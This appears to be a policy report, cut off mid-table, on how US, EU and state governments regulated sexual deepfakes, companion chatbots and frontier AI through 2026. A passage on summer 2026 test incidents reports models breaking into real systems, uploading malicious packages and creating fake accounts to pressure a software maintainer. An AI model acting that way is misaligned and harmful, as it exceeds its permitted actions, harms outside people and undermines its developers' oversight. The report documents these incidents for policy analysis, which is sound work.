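In 2022 and 2023, officials who mentioned sexual deepfakes treated them as an example of a larger problem. That began to change in autumn 2023, when boys at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Two of the girls, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, began lobbying legislators. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X before the company removed them.

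Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that year with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The Senate passed it without a recorded objection and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump, whose wife had campaigned for it, signed it on 19 May 2025. The ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect at once, and platforms' duties began a year later, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

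The first person convicted under the act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who had harassed women he knew with real and AI-generated sexual images. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he received 15 years in September 2026. That term overstates the act's penalties, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The act allows at most two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor.

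Platforms must now let people report intimate images, and must remove each image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026, after reminding 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. It can seek $53,088 per violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

The agency also wrote to twelve "nudify" sites, which make fake nudes, and accused them of having no removal process, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC could not object to the software itself, because the act does not forbid it. The agency appears not to have sued anyone under the act by early December. The Justice Department went further and in June seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department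 seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Free-speech groups object mainly to the 48-hour rule. A platform that has two days to judge a complaint, and risks a large penalty only if it leaves the image up, will tend to remove lawful material too. People could then use false complaints to silence critics. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he would use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The objection did not stop the bill, and nobody in Congress wanted to defend the conduct it banned.

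### Grok and the ban on the tools

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X announced restrictions, but they did not cover people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

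The European Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that this law covers platforms and search engines, so it reached Grok inside X but not standalone nudification apps. Members of the European Parliament from five political groups, from the centre-right to The Left, called for a ban on such apps (Sumsub, 2026).

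Their timing was lucky, because the EU was already amending the AI Act to postpone its high-risk duties. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that members saw the amendment as an opportunity to close the gap. Negotiators agreed the ban in May. It covers systems built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Offenders face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

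The EU's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament's 2023 text had dealt with deepfakes mainly through disclosure, but labelling a fake nude as fake does little to help the woman it depicts. Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU a day after the ban took effect.

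Minnesota passed its own ban on AI nudification in 2026 by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Companies face penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricted speech based on its content and was far too broad. A judge twice refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusals mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, and notes that the company has appealed.

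The free-speech question is therefore still open. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the apps and Musk but considers the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. Courts could strike down Minnesota's ban without threatening the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people for publishing images of someone who did not consent. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a similar law for real photographs in 2020.

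### Companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The following month the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, also sued Character.AI.

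Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to accept this so early in the case and let most of Garcia's claims continue. The company later stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

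Regulators acted after the lawsuits. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion products and protected minors. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting a particular company of breaking the law.

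State legislators moved faster than Congress. New York's law took effect in November 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, and Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263 in May 2026, two weeks after replacing the state's law on algorithmic discrimination.

| | New York, November 2025 | California SB 243, January 2026 | Colorado HB 26-1263, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
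| Products covered | AI companions | Companion chatbots | Public AI services that mainly simulate conversation |
| Suicide and self-harm | Company must detect signs and refer the user to crisis services | Published protocol; annual reports from July 2027 | Protocol; annual reports to the attorney general |
| Telling users it is AI | At the start and every three hours | Where a reasonable person could be misled | Always |
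| Extra duties for minors | None | Reminders every three hours to take a break; measures against sexual images | Age estimates, no rewards for engagement, measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, parental controls |

California lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that he said might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had backed the stricter bill and withdrawn its support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it.

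Colorado's law is broader because it also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, which simulate conversation. It forbids companies to present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). According to an official note from July 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), the law comes with no new money or staff, which makes vigorous enforcement less likely.

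Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigned for the bill, emphasises that it had sponsors from both parties. However, very few Republicans besides the sponsor probably voted for it. The House passed the final version by 42 to 22 and the Senate by 24 to 11, and the votes in favour nearly match the number of Democrats in each chamber.

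Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other companies asked Colorado's attorney general to reconsider his draft rules on chatbots and automated decisions, partly because they would have little time to comply.

The Trump administration has left these laws alone. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, the president called for a federal override that would not displace state laws on child safety. The same month, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like chatbots, including measures against emotional dependence.

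### Why visible victims mattered

| | Disinformation | Sexual deepfakes | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Seldom | The person shown in the image | The user and the family |
| Agreement between US parties | Broke down, especially over federal work | Nearly complete | Broad on protecting minors, weaker on the details |
| Constitutional obstacles | Courts struck down laws in California and Hawaii | Undecided for bans on tools | Few rulings so far |
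| Organised opposition | Satirists, X, conservative legal groups, the Trump administration | xAI and free-speech groups | Business groups, mostly seeking narrower rules |

A law is easier to defend in court when it protects an identifiable victim. Judge Mendez rejected California's election law partly because it required no actual injury, whereas a sexual deepfake injures the person it shows as soon as someone publishes it. Cole describes an August 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possession at home of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse if they show no real child. The software engineer in that case still had to face charges of producing and distributing such material, and would have had no constitutional defence to possession if the images had shown a real child.

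Victims also change what a bill's opponents can ask for. Garcia testified before Congress, and Mani and Berry met legislators repeatedly. A company that wants to defeat a bill after such testimony has to propose an alternative, so it usually asks for a narrower definition or a later start date. But politicians were themselves the most likely victims of election deepfakes, and voters could reasonably suspect them of wanting to suppress ridicule.

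The age of the victims is a rival explanation. Nearly all the well-known chatbot cases involve teenagers, and the tougher duties in California and Colorado protect only minors. For an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot, those laws require little more than a reminder that it is software. Age seems to matter less for sexual deepfakes, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU ban both protect adults too.

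Neither explanation is enough by itself. People whom chatbots falsely accused of crimes were also easy to identify in 2023. An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI that spring, and a Georgia radio host, Mark Walters, did sue in June. Walters lost in 2025, and no legislature appears to have passed a law in response. His injury was slight, since the journalist who received the false claim did not believe it. Victims of biased hiring software may suffer serious harm but rarely know about it. The concerns that produced new laws involved both serious harm and evidence that anyone could understand, such as an image or a chat log.

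### What a careful reader could have foreseen in 2023

A careful reader could have forecast laws on sexual deepfakes with some confidence. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that detected fake video, found almost 15,000 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornography made without consent. Virginia and California passed laws on such material the same year. In March 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on violence against women that would make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Britain's Online Safety Act had made sharing them a crime by October 2023. Someone who read only the fourteen lists would have missed most of this, because the officials responsible for sexual violence did not write them.

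The ban on the tools would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on a large company building one into a social network.

Companion chatbots were a difficult case, though there were warnings. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before its order against ChatGPT, Italy's Garante stopped Replika, an app offering a "virtual friend", from processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, and in 2025 it fined the app's developer €5 million. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change. That October a British judge sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had gone to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. The court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion that encouraged him.

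Someone who had collected these cases could reasonably have expected another death and a lawsuit, but the evidence was too weak to forecast statutes in three American states by 2026. All three cases came from Europe, and the Garante had acted under privacy law, not a law about chatbots. Such warnings are also easier to find in hindsight. A reader collecting alarming stories in 2023 would have included the false accusations too, and would have had little basis for deciding which stories would lead to a law.

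## How has attention to advanced-AI risk risen and fallen since 2022?

None of the five lists from 2022 named advanced-AI risk. Governments took it up in 2023, played it down in 2024 and 2025, and returned to it in 2026. While interest was declining, the EU, California and New York adopted binding rules for the largest models. Congress debated several bills in 2026 but passed none.

### From one sentence to a summit

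The closest thing to a priority on advanced-AI risk in 2022 was the EU Council's category for general-purpose AI, which ministers created to settle how product rules should apply to such systems, not to address catastrophe. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A week later Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety. By the end of August the Commons committee had added its hedged "existential challenge" to its list.

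In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models. In September subcommittee members Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published an outline for a licensing system.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, instead required reporting. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had then needed. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) and the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological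 data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order described the models it targeted as ones that could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to build, enable powerful cyber-attacks, or evade human control.

Two days later, at Sunak's summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but took on no legal obligations. Britain and the United States also announced government AI safety institutes that would test new models.

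### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely, which became known as the kill switch requirement. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. European negotiators had never considered going so far, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

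Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Much of the industry had lobbied against the bill on the grounds that it required too much. Newsom also commissioned an expert report on what to do instead.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to put the order's reporting requirements for AI developers on a regular schedule, but had not finished it.

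The focus of the international summits changed too. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. France named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told attendees that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, though British officials' complaint was that it did too little about national security. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

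Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month as the Paris meeting. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For advanced-AI risk, these changes were mostly in name. The British institute dropped bias from its work but continued to test whether models could help people make weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and CAISI kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

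The British government that took office in July 2024 promised in its first King's Speech to work towards requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to set them.

### Laws passed during the retreat

The EU adopted its AI Act in mid-2024. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and meet the Act's copyright duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission's AI Office can designate smaller models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with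 fines since 2 August 2026.

California tried again with SB 53, which Wiener also sponsored and Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or designated | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
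| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Main duties | Evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus filings on ownership |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
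| Outside testing | Code expects it, with exceptions | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly through a separate EU law | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

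SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both much lighter than SB 1047. Neither requires a kill switch or puts duties on companies that supply computing power. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The RAISE Act lost a similar provision after fierce opposition. Illinois legislators, however, kept independent audits in SB 315, which they passed in spring 2026.

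As CSIS observed, the laws that passed largely repeated promises companies had already made in Seoul, so the companies had less reason to resist. The same people also worked on several of these measures. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and Newsom's expert report. The laws could advance while presidents and summit hosts talked about other things partly because the specialists and campaign groups behind them stayed interested.

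It is unclear how much these laws do. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only three models had used more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26. The count is rough because companies rarely disclose the figure, but by these estimates the EU's rules reached about six times as many models as California's. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reported in 2025 that only three of seven leading firms had done substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that requires a company to publish its framework makes such gaps visible, but the company has to close them only if it has promised to.

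### Mythos and the return of the subject

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered, for the first time in this administration, requiring the most capable models to pass a government review before release. The order Trump signed in early June created only a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

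On 12 June the government went further and issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration opposed regulation, but it restricted these two commercial models without a law written for the purpose.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that its sections on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, closely follow the state laws. Large developers would publish frameworks and report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in danger. They would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft's main addition was to have federally licensed private organisations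 check the largest developers every six months. Its provisions on other subjects included 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Obernolte and Trahan turned the section on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of those below it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

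- A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- If the company also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, it must publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of its models.
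- If its revenue was above $5 billion and its AI spending at least $10 billion, it must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The verifier has to decide whether the precautions are good enough. The test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

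That test may be easy to meet, because the definition sets no maximum level of risk. If a verifier put the chance of a $50 billion disaster at 1% a year, the expected loss would be $500 million a year, and the developer of a widely used model could argue that its benefits were worth far more. But verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because the Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the test. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice.

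A verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings, last up to 90 days and be renewable only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

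No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's detailed account of the June draft mentions neither this power nor the limit on other officials. The sponsors may have added both because the administration had restricted Mythos and Fable on its own authority, but none of them gave that reason when introducing the bill.

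The bill also has a gap that Newsom described in 2024. The Commerce Department could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law, whereas the EU's AI Office could designate such a model.

### The rival proposals

In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a different bill through the summer. Their draft would impose a "duty of care", requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable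 steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

A duty of care is broader than the duties in the FRONTIER Act because a company could break it while complying with every reporting rule. It is also vaguer, so companies would not know exactly what it required until officials or courts had applied it.

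Other members of Congress had their own bills. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

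Anthropic also wrote a bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only after persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. In an emergency, a court order might come too late to be useful. But an official who can act first could also stop a company's main product for political reasons, and the June directive had shown how quickly the government could act.

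### Pre-emption as the price of safety duties

The FRONTIER Act, the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft and Anthropic's bill all combine safety duties with pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Companies want a single national rule, and most Republican leaders want to stop states from writing their own. Supporters of regulation want duties that apply everywhere. The House sponsors accepted both safety duties and pre-emption because a bill with both has a chance of winning votes from both parties.

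Federal proposals to limit state AI regulation have become more favourable to the states since 2025. That year Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal duties in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House proposed a narrower rule under which states could enforce general laws on fraud and child protection but could not regulate AI development. The White House called development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

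The June draft adopted a similar line between development and use, limited it to three years and added the federal safety duties. It would still have removed state rules beyond those on frontier AI. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-made images. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could also displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

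Safety groups attacked the exchange. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it, because it wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

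The July bill added the emergency orders and limited pre-emption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. California's rules on training data and watermarks would apparently survive, as would state laws protecting minors. It is unclear how the bill would affect existing laws, because its text forbids states to impose "new" obligations, but its sponsors describe it in their summary as targeting three laws that states had already passed. Roll Call reported that the pre-emption would last three years.

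People in those states would mainly gain the licensed verifiers and the emergency orders. A federal framework requirement would add little, because California's law already makes developers publish frameworks that anyone in the country can read. New Yorkers would lose their 72-hour deadline if the federal rules kept the June draft's 15 days. All three states would lose the chance to tighten their rules quickly after an accident, and Congress has not shown that it can act quickly. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes pre-emption if the federal standard is too weak.

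The administration has also pressed states directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026, which died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". He later won a seat in that chamber by defeating a sitting senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). White House opposition evidently did not end his career, though voters may not have chosen him because of the bill.

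### Did the test incidents move legislators?

In summer 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic reported four cases between 30 July and 9 September and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

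In a July test by the British institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported no resulting harm.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited one such event when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. She said that "just this week" one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also quotes the other five sponsors, who mention no incidents and talk about the pace of AI, catastrophic risk in general and the need for one national standard. Scott Peters, a California Democrat,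 credited researchers and civil-society groups with improving the June draft.

The dates also suggest that the incident gave Houchin an argument for the bill but did not cause it. The sponsors had published the basic design seven weeks earlier, and the bill's printed text is dated the day before its introduction. Unlike the June draft, the July bill counts a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident. The sponsors may have added this in reaction to Houchin's incident, but they could also have copied it from the state laws, which already included deception.

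The case that the disclosures influenced the Senate rests on timing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September, the day after Anthropic's last disclosure, that senators might introduce a bill within a week. But Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and Roll Call attributed Congress's sudden concern to warnings from the industry. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill in September 2025, long before the incidents. The disclosures very likely added to the urgency, but the senators' public explanations don't establish that they did.

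The momentum lasted less than three weeks. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the elections as essentially gone. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz said any markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until after the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

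Mythos had a clearer effect on policy than the test incidents did. After Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, the White House began considering a review of new models, and officials publicly connected the two. The test incidents were sudden and alarming, like the focusing events that political scientists study, but there was no victim for the public to identify with, as there had been when teenagers who had confided in chatbots died. The companies also announced most of the incidents and gave their own explanations for them.

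### The elections and where the bills stand

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many of its members want stricter AI rules but Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so opponents of regulation still hold a strong position. Londono sees this as a reason for a lighter bill. After the elections, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

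Republicans are split over AI safety. Obernolte, Houchin, Hawley and Moran have all sponsored safety bills, and Thom Tillis, a retiring senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax", although he wanted industry to regulate itself first. Democrats disagree mainly about pre-emption. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
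|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Would bar state rules on model development for three years | Not introduced as one bill; sponsors moved the frontier section into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Would bar state rules on three frontier subjects | Sent to two House committees in July; not passed |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Would override state AI laws | Talks stalled in September; not passed |
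| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Not a main feature | Introduced in 2025; not passed |
| Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill | Not a main feature | Introduced; not passed |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Not a main feature | Introduced in September; not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Would override some state laws | Company promised to rewrite the pre-emption clause |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was referred to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

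### Which ideas from 2023 survived

The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order has lasted best. The order had legal force for less than fifteen months, yet California, New York and the Republican and Democratic sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all adopted its threshold. The bill also keeps the order's three dangers almost unchanged. It defines catastrophic risk by assistance with CBRN or cyber weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crimes carried out without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of a developer or user.

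The definition of the harm became more exact. At Bletchley, governments recognised possible "catastrophic" harm without saying how much harm would count. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, but this one is far below the extinction risk described in the 2023 statement. A disaster that kills 51 people is within the range of industrial accidents that governments already regulate. Only Sanders and Casar's ban is aimed mainly at the risk of extinction.

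Reporting requirements have become stricter. Biden's order required companies to report their training and test results to the government, and newer laws add publication requirements and deadlines for reporting accidents. Outside testing continues, but there is less agreement about it. Companies already let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and Illinois legislators voted to require audits, but California and New York dropped that requirement. CSIS found in June 2026 that the kill switch had lost support among state legislators, though Lieu and Moran have since proposed it in Congress.

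The idea of licensing developers has been dropped. Under the system Altman described, a company would have needed permission before releasing a powerful model. The FRONTIER Act would instead license the verifiers, and a developer could release its model unless the commerce secretary blocked it. Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, now campaign for a federal testing programme. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would both allow the government to block a release, which would do part of what licensing would have done, but the government would have to discover the danger in time to act.

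## How well did the early lists predict what followed?

The Commons committee listed twelve challenges in August 2023. Two have led to binding action in the United Kingdom, and nine have led to it in at least one of the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China, so the list's score depends mostly on which jurisdictions are counted. Of the fourteen lists, this one is the best to test because it is the most varied and its members defined each item in a line. Nobody appears to have scored it before, so the coding below is this report's own, and another coder would probably disagree about several items.

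### A code for outcomes

Each challenge gets a score for the furthest step officials took on it between 31 August 2023, when the committee published its list, and 6 December 2026.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing formal, or only bills and laws that are not in force |
| 1 | Guidance, a voluntary code, public funding or a formal review |
| 2 | An authority or court acted against a named party under existing law, or an agency issued a binding rule |
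| 3 | A new statute in force that puts duties or liability on people who make or use AI |
| R | Added if a court or later government has undone an important binding measure on the same concern |

A score of 2 or 3 is a hit, and a score of 0 or 1 is a false alarm. EU regulations count as statutes, and the laws of US states and EU member states count towards "any major jurisdiction". The *AI policy map* (2026) by Oxera, an economics consultancy, sorts European policies similarly, separating legislation, binding regulations and guidance.

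| Challenge | UK law | Any major jurisdiction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
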